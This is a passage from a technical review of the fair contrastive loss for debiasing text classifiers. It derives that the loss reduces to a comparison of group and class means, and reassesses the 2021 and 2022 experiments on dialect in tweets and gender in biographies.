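The example batch has four tweets, one for each combination of mood and dialect, and the temperature is 0.5. The anchor is the happy AAE tweet. One other tweet shares its dialect and another shares its mood, so $1/|P_i|$ and $1/|G_i|$ both equal 1. The last three columns show the direction in which gradient descent moves each scaled similarity, with positive numbers for a pull and negative numbers for a push.

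| Neighbour | Cosine | Scaled similarity | Softmax weight | Attribute term | Task term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, AAE | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.534 | −0.466 | −0.534 | −1 |
| Happy, SAE | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.358 | +0.358 | +0.642 | +1 |
| Sad, SAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.108 | +0.108 | −0.108 | 0 |

The sad AAE tweet is the anchor's nearest neighbour, which suggests that the vectors encode dialect more strongly than mood. Both terms push this tweet away, the attribute term because it shares the anchor's dialect and the task term because its mood is different. Both terms pull the happy tweet in Standard American English (SAE) closer. The attribute term pulls the sad SAE tweet closer because its dialect differs from the anchor's, and the task term pushes it away by exactly the same amount because its mood differs.

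The sums are whole numbers for any choice of cosines, although none of the separate movements here is. Each softmax weight appears with a plus sign in the attribute column and a minus sign in the task column, so it cancels when the columns are added. At $\tau = 0.01$, nearly all the softmax weight would fall on the sad AAE tweet. The attribute column would then be almost zero throughout, but the sums would still be −1, +1 and 0.

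### The two denominators cancel

The same thing happens in any batch. Let $T_i$ be the set of other examples with the anchor's task label. The two contrastive terms for anchor $i$ contain the same quantity, $\log \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}$, once with each sign. It drops out, which leaves

$$\ell_i^{\,\mathrm{task}} - \ell_i^{\,\mathrm{attribute}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j \in G_i} h_i \cdot h_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j \in T_i} h_i \cdot h_j\right).$$

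The contrastive part of the objective is the anchor's average cosine to its own group minus its average cosine to its own class, all divided by the temperature. For the happy AAE tweet, this is $(0.8 - 0.6)/0.5 = 0.4$. Computing the two losses separately gives the same result, $1.027 - 0.627 = 0.4$.

Without the denominators, the loss lacks several features of contrastive learning. The temperature no longer makes training concentrate on near neighbours, and only rescales $\beta$. For tweets, the 2022 experiments used $\tau = 0.01$ and a weight of about 0.02, so by the published formula the difference between the average cosines entered the objective with a weight of about 2. The loss also pulls every example in $T_i$ equally, rather than pulling distant ones only weakly.

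The cancellation also determines which pairs of examples interact:

| Pair | Movement of the scaled similarity |
|---|---|
| Same label, different attribute | Pull of $1/\lvert T_i\rvert$ |
| Different label, same attribute | Push of $1/\lvert G_i\rvert$ |
| Same label, same attribute | $1/\lvert T_i\rvert - 1/\lvert G_i\rvert$, which is zero if the sets are equally large |
| Different label, different attribute | None |

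The contrastive terms thus never directly separate a happy AAE tweet from a sad SAE tweet, although a sentiment classifier has to tell them apart. The two can still move apart indirectly, because the happy AAE tweet pushes away sad AAE tweets, which pull sad SAE tweets along with them. The cross-entropy also separates all happy tweets from all sad ones.

In Moji's training data, pairs that differ in both sentiment and dialect are very common. A batch of 100 tweets with the dataset's proportions has 40 happy AAE tweets, 10 happy SAE, 10 sad AAE and 40 sad SAE. For a happy AAE anchor, the other 39 happy AAE tweets and the 40 sad SAE tweets exert no net force. The 10 happy SAE tweets each pull the anchor closer with a strength of 1/49, and the 10 sad AAE tweets each push it away with the same strength.

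This result holds only if the two terms have the same weight, the same temperature and the same set of examples in the denominator. If the task term has the larger weight, the objective is equivalent to the cancelled expression plus some ordinary supervised contrastive loss. If the attribute term has the larger weight, some of the reversed loss remains, and it still tends to act mainly on near neighbours.

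The cancellation follows from the published equations, but software may depart from them. *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the library used for the 2022 experiments, and its example tunes the method with two separate weights. Setting them to different values gives a different loss from the one analysed here. In the original contrastive method, Khosla and colleagues also multiplied their loss by the temperature $\tau$ during training to keep the gradients stable. In a program that keeps this step, the temperature would disappear from the cancelled expression.

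### From pairs to averages

Adding up the loss over a whole batch simplifies it further. Take a group of $n$ vectors of length 1 whose mean is $\mu$. The dot products between all members, including each vector with itself, add up to $n^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Each of the $n$ vectors has a dot product of 1 with itself. Removing these and dividing by the $n - 1$ other members gives the sum of the members' average cosines to the rest of their group:

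$$F(n, \mu) = \frac{n^2 \lVert \mu \rVert^2 - n}{n-1}.$$

The contrastive part of the objective is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_{g} F(n_g, \mu_g) - \sum_{c} F(n_c, \mu_c)\right),$$

where $g$ runs over the demographic groups and $c$ over the task classes. For a given batch, this expression depends on the vectors only through the group means and the class means. Two batches with the same means have the same loss, however differently the individual vectors are arranged.

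For Moji the formula becomes easier to read. Its training data has equally many tweets in each dialect and equally many in each mood. In a batch with the same balance,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}} = \frac{N^2}{4(N-2)\,\tau}\left(\lVert \mu_{\mathrm{AAE}} - \mu_{\mathrm{SAE}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_{\mathrm{happy}} - \mu_{\mathrm{sad}} \rVert^2\right).$$

Training moves the average AAE and SAE vectors closer together and the average happy and sad vectors farther apart. With equal weights, the method's comparison of thousands of pairs of tweets reduces to a comparison of these two distances.

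### Equal means and linear attackers

Matching the groups' averages is exactly what is needed to hide an attribute from linear attackers. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same mean vector. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy is convex, and so is the hinge loss used to train the linear support vector machine that served as an attacker in the 2021 trials.

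The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. Suppose an attacker computes the score $b + v \cdot h$ from each vector.

1. Because the score is linear, its average over a group is the score of the group's mean, $b + v \cdot \mu_g$.
2. Because the loss is convex, the attacker's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would have if it gave that average score to every member.
3. If the means are equal, the average score is the same number for every group. The attacker's loss is then no lower than that of an attacker who ignores the vectors and always gives that number.

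Conversely, suppose no linear predictor has lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ must be zero at the constant guess, which Belrose and colleagues show is possible only if the means are equal. If the means differ, moving $v$ slightly in the direction of their difference lowers the loss.

"Defeats every linear attacker" has a precise meaning here that doesn't cover every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other when the means are equal. Suppose the first coordinate is 0.1 for 90 per cent of AAE tweets and −0.9 for the rest, the SAE tweets have the same values with the opposite sign, and nothing else differs between the dialects. Both groups average zero, but a rule that checks only whether the coordinate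 is positive is right 90 per cent of the time. A logistic classifier trained to minimise its loss won't find this rule, because the few large errors raise the loss as much as the many small successes lower it, but a cleverer search might.

A non-linear attacker can still recover the dialect when the two means are equal. For example, half of the AAE vectors could lie at each end of a horizontal axis, and half of the SAE vectors at each end of a vertical axis. Both means are then zero, so the attribute part of the cancelled loss is at its lowest possible value, but a small neural network can identify every tweet's dialect. Shen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their method assumes a linear attacker, and the loss's dependence on means gives a mathematical reason for that limitation.

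The example also weakens another argument for the reversed sign. In 2022 Shen and colleagues reasoned that minimising a contrastive loss maximises mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable contains about another, so reversing the sign should reduce the information the vectors contain about the attribute. But contrastive losses provide a lower bound on mutual information, and reducing that bound does not limit the mutual information itself.

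The task term can still give some protection against non-linear attackers. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance from the class mean is $1 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, so lengthening a class's mean vector packs the class more tightly. In the extreme case, all happy tweets share one vector, and no attacker can tell which of them are in AAE. This may be why a neural attacker did little better than chance on the tweets in the 2022 retest, even though the attribute part of the loss acts only on averages.

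### What happens when mood and dialect are correlated

In Moji's training data, 80 per cent of the AAE tweets are happy and only 20 per cent of the SAE tweets are. Suppose that an encoder has removed dialect perfectly within each mood, so that the average happy vector $m_{\mathrm{happy}}$ is the same in both dialects and so is the average sad vector $m_{\mathrm{sad}}$. The means of the two dialects still differ, because they contain different proportions of happy tweets:

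$$\mu_{\mathrm{AAE}} - \mu_{\mathrm{SAE}} = (0.8 - 0.2)\,(m_{\mathrm{happy}} - m_{\mathrm{sad}}).$$

The difference is zero only if the happy and sad means coincide, in which case a linear classifier can't predict mood either. He and colleagues prove more generally that when a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute are associated, equalising the group means both overall and within each class removes any linear signal for the task. They found the same conflict in embeddings of face photographs. After the method from *LEACE* equalised the overall means, attackers could still detect the attribute among people with the same task label in all four encoders.

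Which of the two does the fair contrastive loss achieve? The answer comes from writing the dialect and mood means in terms of the four combinations. Let $m_{\mathrm{hA}}$ be the mean vector of happy AAE tweets, $m_{\mathrm{sS}}$ that of sad SAE tweets, and so on. With Moji's proportions, the difference of squared distances in the loss becomes

$$0.64\,\left(m_{\mathrm{hA}} - m_{\mathrm{sS}}\right)\cdot\left(m_{\mathrm{sA}} - m_{\mathrm{hS}}\right).$$

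If the dataset had equal numbers of all four combinations, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.64 and the rest would stay the same. The skew therefore makes the contrastive terms about a third weaker but does not change which arrangement minimises them. The minimum is −2.56, reached when all happy tweets are at one point and all sad tweets are at the opposite point, so tweets of the same mood do not differ by dialect.

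The two dialect means are then 1.2 apart, so minimising the loss does not equalise them. The lowest loss for any arrangement with equal dialect means is −0.64, which is higher than the minimum. The attribute term alone would equalise the overall means, but combined with the task term it favours removing dialect differences within each mood.

This is probably the more useful outcome for fairness, since equalized odds compares people with the same true label. Some leakage remains on skewed data even when the loss is at its minimum, because an attacker can still guess the dialect from the mood.

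### Several classes can share one point

The cancellation causes another problem when there are more than two classes. In the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, the denominator spreads the classes out by penalising an anchor's similarity to members of every other class. Once the denominators cancel, the loss pushes apart only examples with the same attribute, and this push depends only on their average similarity.

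Suppose four professions are equally common, each has equal numbers of men and women, and all biographies of a profession have the same vector. In one arrangement, the four vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, as far apart as possible. In another, surgeons and physicians share one point, while nurses and dietitians share the opposite point. In both arrangements, the mean vector is zero for men and for women. At $\tau = 0.5$ and in a large batch, the combined contrastive terms equal −2 per anchor in both arrangements, but the ordinary supervised contrastive loss is 0.52 lower per anchor for the tetrahedron.

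The cross-entropy term therefore has to separate surgeons from physicians. In their 2021 paper, Shen and colleagues also tested a version without this term, training the encoder on the contrastive terms alone and then training a logistic classifier to predict professions from the finished vectors. Its accuracy on the 28 professions was 56.6 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for joint training. They took the drop as evidence that training needs explicit class information for this task, and suggested that a larger number of classes makes it harder for the optimiser to separate them. The derivation points to a more specific possible cause, which is that the contrastive terms do little to push some of the classes apart.

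### The per-class variant

In 2022 Shen and colleagues presented two versions of the attribute term, named after the criteria they were meant to serve. Both include the reversed sign in their definition, so the objective adds them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}, \qquad \alpha = \beta.$$

The demographic-parity version is the 2021 loss in new notation. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(P, Q)$ stands for the contrastive loss with positives $P$ and comparison set $Q$, the examples in its denominator, then

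$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl\text{-}dp}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(P, Q), \qquad Q(i) = \{q \neq i\}, \qquad P(i) = \{p \in Q(i) : a_p = a_i\}.$$

The equal-opportunity version compares an anchor only with examples that have the same task label, and averages the result over the set $Y$ of classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl\text{-}eo}} = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(P_y, Q_y),$$

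$$Q_y(i) = \{q \neq i : y_q = y\}, \qquad P_y(i) = \{p \in Q_y(i) : a_p = a_i\}.$$

For a happy AAE tweet, the attribute term uses the other happy AAE tweets as positives and the happy SAE tweets as negatives, and leaves out sad tweets. The aim is to make the attribute unrecoverable among examples with the same label. If that succeeded completely, the predictions would satisfy both equalized odds and equal opportunity. Chi and colleagues pursued the same aim with their own conditional loss.

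The denominators no longer cancel, because the task term compares the anchor with the whole batch and the attribute term compares it with one class. Averaging over classes is a second obstacle, because each anchor belongs to only one class. Dividing by $|Y|$ therefore halves the attribute term's weight on Moji and divides it by 28 on the biographies, even when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal.

The four-tweet batch from the earlier example is too small to show the difference because the anchor has no positive within its class, so we add a second happy AAE tweet whose cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.9. With $\tau = 0.5$ and equal weights, the two versions change the anchor's scaled similarities as follows.

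| Neighbour | Cosine | Demographic-parity version | Equal-opportunity version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 0.9 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Sad, AAE | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Happy, SAE | 0.6 | +0.50 | +0.46 |
| Sad, SAE | 0.0 | 0 | −0.07 |

In the per-class version, the task term does push the sad SAE tweet away, because the attribute term no longer pulls it back. This version also depends on the distances between individual tweets, so it can't be reduced to a comparison of means.

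But the softmax weights make the pull on distant examples weak again. The 2022 experiments used a temperature of 0.01 for this version too, which gives the happy AAE tweet at cosine 0.9 practically all of the within-class softmax weight and the happy SAE tweet at 0.6 about one ten-trillionth of it. The attribute term then has almost no effect on either tweet, because the push on the first is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the pull on the second is negligible. An anchor surrounded by tweets in its own dialect gets almost no pull towards the other dialect, which may be one reason why this version left much more of the dialect signal in the tweets than the demographic-parity version did.

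## The first trials on tweets, hate speech and biographies (2021)

In 2021 Shen and colleagues tested the fair contrastive loss on three text tasks and one image task. On tweets, it hid most of the dialect signal and made error rates much more equal. On biographies, it hid much of the information about gender, but the classifier treated men and women as unequally as before.

### How the trials worked

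Each trial trained a two-layer encoder and a final classification layer on vectors from a frozen network. The vectors came from DeepMoji for the tweets and from BERT for the biographies. For hate speech, they came from a small recurrent network that the researchers trained on the task and then froze.

The trials compared several ways of training those layers. The baseline used cross-entropy alone. One alternative applied INLP to the baseline's vectors, and another used the three adversaries with the diversity penalty. The contrastive loss was tested in two versions. The joint version trained the encoder on the cross-entropy and both contrastive terms together. The pipelined version trained the encoder on the contrastive terms alone, then fitted a logistic classifier to the resulting vectors. The attacker was linear, and every result is an average over ten runs.

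All the debiasing methods have settings that trade accuracy against fairness. Shen and colleagues found each method's best accuracy on the development data, then chose the setting with the smallest TPR gap at close to that accuracy. This rule favours accuracy, so a method that could halve the gap by losing five points of accuracy would score little better for it. They wrote that a standard way of choosing settings was "desperately needed".

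### Tweets

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Leakage from $h$ | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.1% | 40.2 | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| INLP | 72.8% | 36.8 | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Three adversaries | 74.5% | 30.6 | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| Contrastive, joint | 75.8% | 13.9 | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Contrastive, pipelined | 76.0% | 14.4 | 57.0% | 55.4% |

The joint version cut the TPR gap by about two thirds and removed 84 per cent of the attacker's advantage over guessing. INLP removed about half of that advantage, and the adversaries removed only a tenth. The contrastive results also varied less. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.4 points for the joint version and 2.9 for the adversaries. Accuracy rose because the test tweets lack the link between dialect and mood that the training tweets have.

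The adversaries could probably have done better than these figures suggest. Han and colleagues, from the same research group, had tested the same kind of ensemble on the same dataset a few months earlier. They reported a gap of 8.4 points for one mood and 24.7 for the other, a root mean square of 18.5, compared with 30.6 here. Their untreated classifier had a combined gap of 41.0, almost the same as in the later trial, so the difference seems to come from how each team tuned the adversaries. If the adversaries' gap were 18.5 here too, the contrastive method's lead would shrink from 17 points to less than 5. When Shen and colleagues retested the methods in 2022, the adversaries had the smaller gap.

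The advantage in leakage looks more secure. Shen and colleagues varied the number of INLP rounds, the weight of the adversaries' loss and the contrastive weight $\beta$, and plotted accuracy against leakage for each setting. The contrastive method did best on both measures, while INLP and the adversaries could reduce leakage further only by losing accuracy.

### Hate speech and the author's age

The hate speech data come from Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. They collected tweets that earlier researchers had labelled for hate speech, and used face-analysis software to estimate each author's age from the profile photograph. They avoided inferring age from the tweets, because differences between the groups could then come from the same words that the classifier takes as input. The trial compared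 authors aged up to 29, the median age in the English data, with older authors.

These age labels are noisy. In a check of 50 English-language users, the software's label matched the one chosen by most human annotators for 86 per cent of users. If the other 14 per cent are random errors and the groups are about equal in size, the measured TPR gap and the attacker's measured advantage will both be about 72 per cent of their true size.

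The differences between methods were small. Without debiasing, accuracy was 85.0 per cent, the TPR gap was 18.0 points and leakage was 62.7 per cent. The joint contrastive version lowered the gap to 13.5 points and leakage to 52.8 per cent, and its accuracy was 83.6 per cent. INLP had almost the same gap (13.4 points) and accuracy (83.8 per cent), but more leakage (56.8 per cent). The adversaries barely changed the gap, which was 17.3 points with a standard deviation of 3.5.

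### Biographies

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Leakage from $h$ | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 82.2% | 16.7 | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| INLP | 79.4% | 15.5 | 92.8% | 67.0% |
| Three adversaries | 79.7% | 16.8 | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Contrastive, joint | 81.7% | 16.8 | 75.2% | 66.4% |
| Contrastive, pipelined | 56.6% | 7.4 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Without debiasing, a linear attacker could identify gender almost perfectly. Joint contrastive training reduced the attacker's accuracy by 24 points and lowered task accuracy by only half a point, but the TPR gap did not fall. Adversarial training also removed much of the information about gender without making the classifier's errors any more equal.

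Some of the remaining leakage is unavoidable, because a person's profession is itself a clue to gender. From the counts of men and women in each profession that Shen and colleagues published in 2022, we can calculate that guessing the more common gender in each person's profession would be right 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for always guessing "male". The untreated vectors leaked 36.5 percentage points more than profession alone would, and the joint contrastive vectors 12.5 points more, so the method removed about two thirds of the avoidable leakage.

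In *Null It Out*, INLP nearly halved the gap in error rates on BERT vectors of the biographies but lowered accuracy by almost six points. In the 2021 trial, it barely reduced the gap and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The selection rule may explain part of the difference. Extra rounds of projection reduce both the gap and accuracy, so a rule that keeps accuracy close to its best value favours fewer rounds. The 2021 trial also applied INLP to different vectors, taken from the trained encoder.

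### Why the pipelined version failed on biographies

Leaving out the cross-entropy did no harm on tweets or hate speech. On hate speech, the pipelined version was 84.0 per cent accurate, slightly better than the joint version. On biographies, however, its accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. It had the smallest gap there, but a small gap means less when a classifier makes so many mistakes, because a model that got every profession wrong would have a gap of zero.

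Shen and colleagues attributed the drop to the missing class information. They argued that the joint version failed to reduce the gap because, with as many as 28 professions to classify, the vectors scatter and the contrastive terms do less to reduce bias.

The cancelled denominators suggest a more specific cause for the drop in accuracy, although the trials did not test it. The contrastive terms allow several professions to be mapped to the same point, and the pipelined encoder was trained without the cross-entropy that would separate them. With only two classes, the loss is still lowest when the classes are at opposite points.

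The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because in the image trial, which had 12 classes of activity, the pipelined version was 57.7 per cent accurate, against 59.0 per cent without debiasing. The frozen vectors may matter too. For hate speech and images, they came from networks already trained on the task, and DeepMoji had been trained to predict emojis, which is close to predicting mood. BERT had no comparable training on professions. The contrastive terms may therefore preserve an existing separation between classes but be unable to create one among 28 professions.

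### Nurses and surgeons

To test their explanation, Shen and colleagues trained new classifiers on just two professions, nurse and surgeon.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Leakage from $h$ | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 96.6% | 16.7 | 99.1% | 90.3% |
| INLP | 96.6% | 15.8 | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| Three adversaries | 96.4% | 10.4 | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Contrastive, joint | 94.6% | 4.9 | 85.6% | 85.6% |

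The contrastive loss now reduced the gap by about 70 per cent. Shen and colleagues called the two-point loss of accuracy small, but mistakes rose by about 60 per cent, from 3.4 to 5.4 per hundred biographies. They also wrote that neither other method could reduce the gap effectively. That is fair for INLP but understates the adversarial method, which cut the gap by more than a third with almost no loss of accuracy.

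Most of the 85.6 per cent leakage follows from the task. In the training data, 91 per cent of the nurses are women and 85 per cent of the surgeons are men, so guessing gender from profession alone is right 88.5 per cent of the time. If a classifier is right 94.6 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to gender, guessing gender from its predictions is right about 84 per cent of the time. The attacker did only slightly better than this, and it did no better with $h$ than with the output. The vectors therefore seem to have contained little about gender that a linear attacker could use beyond the predicted profession. Gender can evidently remain easy to guess even when error rates become almost equal.

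The result is consistent with the explanation that having many classes weakened the method, but other factors could also have contributed. Nurse and surgeon are two of the larger professions and both have a strong gender imbalance, so the test changed more than the number of classes. Shen and colleagues reported that the untreated 28-class model had an accuracy of 73.6 per cent and a gap of 21.6 points on the same two professions. They did not give these figures for the contrastive 28-class model, so the table does not show how much the extra classes had weakened the method on these professions.

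### The two loss terms and the training time

Shen and colleagues also trained models with cross-entropy and only one of the two contrastive terms. On tweets, the full loss beat both reduced versions on every measure. On images, the full loss had the best accuracy and roughly matched the best results for bias. They named the biographies as the second dataset for this test, but their discussion covers the images instead. They presented the results in a chart without exact figures.

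The cancellation may be one reason the terms work better together. With equal weights, the task term removes the reversed loss's bias towards nearby examples, so training can also move distant examples that differ only in dialect.

The contrastive method was much faster to train than the adversaries. The table shows each method's GPU time relative to the untreated classifier.

| Task | Contrastive, joint | Contrastive, pipelined | Three adversaries |
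|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.5 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Hate speech | 1.9 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Biographies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

These figures measure the time each model took to reach its reported result, not the time per training step. Training stopped when results on the development data no longer improved, and the researchers tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for each method. A method that needs more computation per step can therefore finish sooner, which is how the joint version could take less time than the untreated classifier on biographies.

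The training times with adversaries also depend on how long the adversaries are trained. In the 2022 experiments, Shen and colleagues trained each adversary for up to 100 passes through the data after every pass of the encoder. If they used a similar schedule in 2021, it would account for much of the extra time. The encoder here was also very small, and the adversaries would probably take up a smaller share of the total time if a large language model had to be trained as well.

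### A single score for accuracy and fairness

Shen and colleagues summarised each method's results in one trade-off score:

$$\mathrm{Tradeoff} = \tfrac{1}{2}N(\mathrm{Accuracy}) + \tfrac{1}{4}N(1-\mathrm{GAP}) + \tfrac{1}{8}N(1-L_h) + \tfrac{1}{8}N(1-L_{\hat{y}})$$

Here $L_h$ and $L_{\hat{y}}$ are the leakage from the representation and from the output, with percentages written as fractions. $N$ divides each value by the best value any compared method achieved on the same dataset. Accuracy makes up half of the score, and the TPR gap and leakage make up a quarter each. The joint contrastive version had or tied for the highest score on all four tasks.

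On biographies, the contrastive model scored 0.93, compared with 0.76 for the untreated classifier, although it was slightly less accurate and its gap in error rates was no smaller. The whole improvement in the score came from reduced leakage. Someone who cared only about equal error rates would therefore have had no reason to prefer the contrastive model, which is not apparent from the score alone.

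The pipelined version scored 0.84 on biographies, also well above the untreated classifier, even though it got 43 per cent of the professions wrong. Its accuracy was 69 per cent of the best accuracy, which contributed 0.34 to the score. It had the best gap and the lowest leakage on both measures, so it received the full 0.50 for fairness.

Because the score is relative to the best competitor, a perfect score doesn't mean a model is free of bias. The joint version scored 1.00 on tweets even though its TPR gap was 13.9 points. Adding or removing a competitor can also change the scores of all the other methods.

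Three of the method's developers, Han, Baldwin and Cohn, later criticised such comparisons more generally in *Fair Enough* (2023). They point out that every way of combining fairness results into one number builds in assumptions about what fairness is. They also show that inconsistent rules for choosing settings can put a method at a disadvantage under a particular measure. They recommend that researchers report how they combined their results, and propose comparing the area under each method's whole accuracy–fairness curve, so that the ranking does not depend on a single setting.

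## The 2022 retest: stronger attackers and better-tuned rivals

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen and colleagues retested the contrastive loss on the tweets and the biographies. The loss hid the sensitive attribute better than any rival method, but most of the rivals now had more equal error rates. On the biographies, the gap between men and women was no smaller with the contrastive loss than without debiasing.

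### What changed from 2021

The classifiers had the same design as before, with two trainable layers on top of frozen DeepMoji or BERT vectors, but the comparison differed in four ways.

- The attacker was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, so it could also find non-linear traces of the attribute.
- Every method ran in the fairlib library, with the same code for training and evaluation.
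- A new rule decided which settings of each method to report.
- Three of the new rivals do not try to hide the attribute.

The new rule uses the distance to an ideal point. Fairness here means 100 minus the root-mean-square TPR gap, so a classifier with no errors would score 100 for both accuracy and fairness. The distance of any other classifier from that point is

$$\mathrm{DTO} = \sqrt{(100-\mathrm{Accuracy})^2 + (100-\mathrm{Fairness})^2}.$$

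For each method, the researchers kept the setting with the smallest distance on the development data. In 2021 they had considered only settings close to the method's best accuracy, so they could not choose one that lost a few points of accuracy but had a much smaller gap. In 2022 they could, and how much each point of accuracy counted against fairness depended on the classifier's scores. For a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy and a fairness of 90, one point of accuracy shortens the distance as much as 2.5 points of fairness. The formula does not include leakage, so the tuning did not reward hiding the attribute.

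Two of the new rivals act directly on the classifier's errors. FairBatch changes how often training draws examples from each group to even out the groups' results. EO-GLB adds a penalty for differences between the groups' cross-entropy, which in effect gives some examples more weight. The third rival, Gate, uses demographic information to make predictions instead of hiding it. It adds this information to the text's vector and balances the training data so that the classifier doesn't learn misleading correlations.

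### The results

Each figure in the table is a percentage averaged over five runs. "Contrastive" is the demographic-parity version, which mixes the groups across the whole batch, and "contrastive, per class" is the equal-opportunity version, which mixes them within each class.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
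|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Three adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Gate | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
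| Contrastive, per class | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On tweets, the contrastive loss reduced the TPR gap from 38.8 points to 11.9, and the adversaries reduced it to 9.6. The difference in leakage was much larger. An attacker identified the dialect 54.2 per cent of the time after contrastive training and 78.8 per cent after adversarial training.

On biographies, the contrastive loss again had the lowest leakage, but its fairness of 84.3 was slightly below the untreated classifier's 85.1. That difference is no larger than the spread between runs, so the loss probably had no effect on fairness. The untreated classifier was also closer to the ideal point, at a distance of 23.2 compared with 23.9. For someone who cared only about accuracy and equal errors, leaving out the contrastive terms would have worked just as well.

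The search for settings selected a weight of 0.00012 for the contrastive terms on biographies, about 170 times smaller than the 0.020 it selected for tweets. A larger weight can reduce the gap, but it greatly lowers accuracy. In their paper on fairlib, Shen and colleagues plotted the results for many weights on the biographies. Among settings with at least 70 per cent accuracy, the contrastive loss reached a fairness of about 89, while INLP reached about 95.

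Gate had the highest accuracy on both datasets and a fairness above 90, although the attacker could recover the attribute every time. Balancing the groups within each class of the training data also worked well. The fairlib paper reports that this gave 75.4 per cent accuracy and a fairness of 87.8 on tweets, about the same as the contrastive loss. On biographies, it raised accuracy to 83.8 per cent and fairness to 90.5.

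### The 2021 and 2022 rankings

The next table compares the two papers' results for the methods that both tested. The leakage figures come from a linear attacker in 2021 and a neural one in 2022.

| Method | Tweets: TPR gap | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: TPR gap | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 40.2 → 38.8 | 85.8 → 87.9 | 16.7 → 14.9 | 99.2 → 98.0 |
| INLP | 36.8 → 14.4 | 68.2 → 86.7 | 15.5 → 11.4 | 92.8 → 97.6 |
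| Three adversaries | 30.6 → 9.6 | 82.0 → 78.8 | 16.8 → 9.4 | 71.4 → 88.6 |
| Contrastive | 13.9 → 11.9 | 55.8 → 54.2 | 16.8 → 15.7 | 75.2 → 76.3 |

The contrastive loss did about as well as before, but its rivals improved. The adversaries' gap on tweets fell by 21 points, so the contrastive loss went from clearly ahead of them to slightly behind. The fairlib paper credits better tuning and selection of settings for the improvement in INLP, FairBatch and the adversaries. The lead in equal error rates that Shen and colleagues reported in 2021 therefore seems to have come mostly from poor tuning of the rival methods.

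In the fairlib paper, a single well-tuned adversary worked about as well as an ensemble. It reached a fairness of 89.3 on tweets and 90.7 on biographies, compared with 90.4 and 90.6 for three adversaries with the diversity penalty.

The contrastive loss still had the lowest leakage on tweets, and it now had the lowest on biographies too. The adversaries had leaked slightly less on biographies in 2021, although their results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Their leakage later rose from 71.4 to 88.6 per cent, which could be due to the stronger attacker, the new selection rule, or both. The selection rule could matter because the setting that gives the smallest gap is not necessarily the one that hides gender best.

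### From two professions to eight

Shen and colleagues suspected that the contrastive loss fails on biographies because they span 28 professions. To test this, they built four smaller datasets. The first contained only nurses and surgeons. Each later one added two more professions, first photographers and teachers, then dentists and psychologists, and finally software engineers and models.

With two professions, the demographic-parity version had one of the smallest distances to the ideal point. The contrastive versions were still competitive with four and six professions, but had the largest distances with eight. With four or more professions, both versions improved fairness only slightly. The researchers took this as confirmation that the loss works less well with more classes. They published the results as a chart without exact figures.

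The gender imbalance changed along with the number of professions. Nurses and surgeons have very different proportions of men and women, while the professions added next are less lopsided. We can use the paper's counts of men and women in each profession to calculate how often someone could correctly guess a person's gender from their profession alone.

| Professions | Training biographies | Gender guessed correctly from profession |
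|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,145 | 88.5% |
| 4 | 47,449 | 74.2% |
| 6 | 68,873 | 70.8% |
| 8 | 78,232 | 72.3% |

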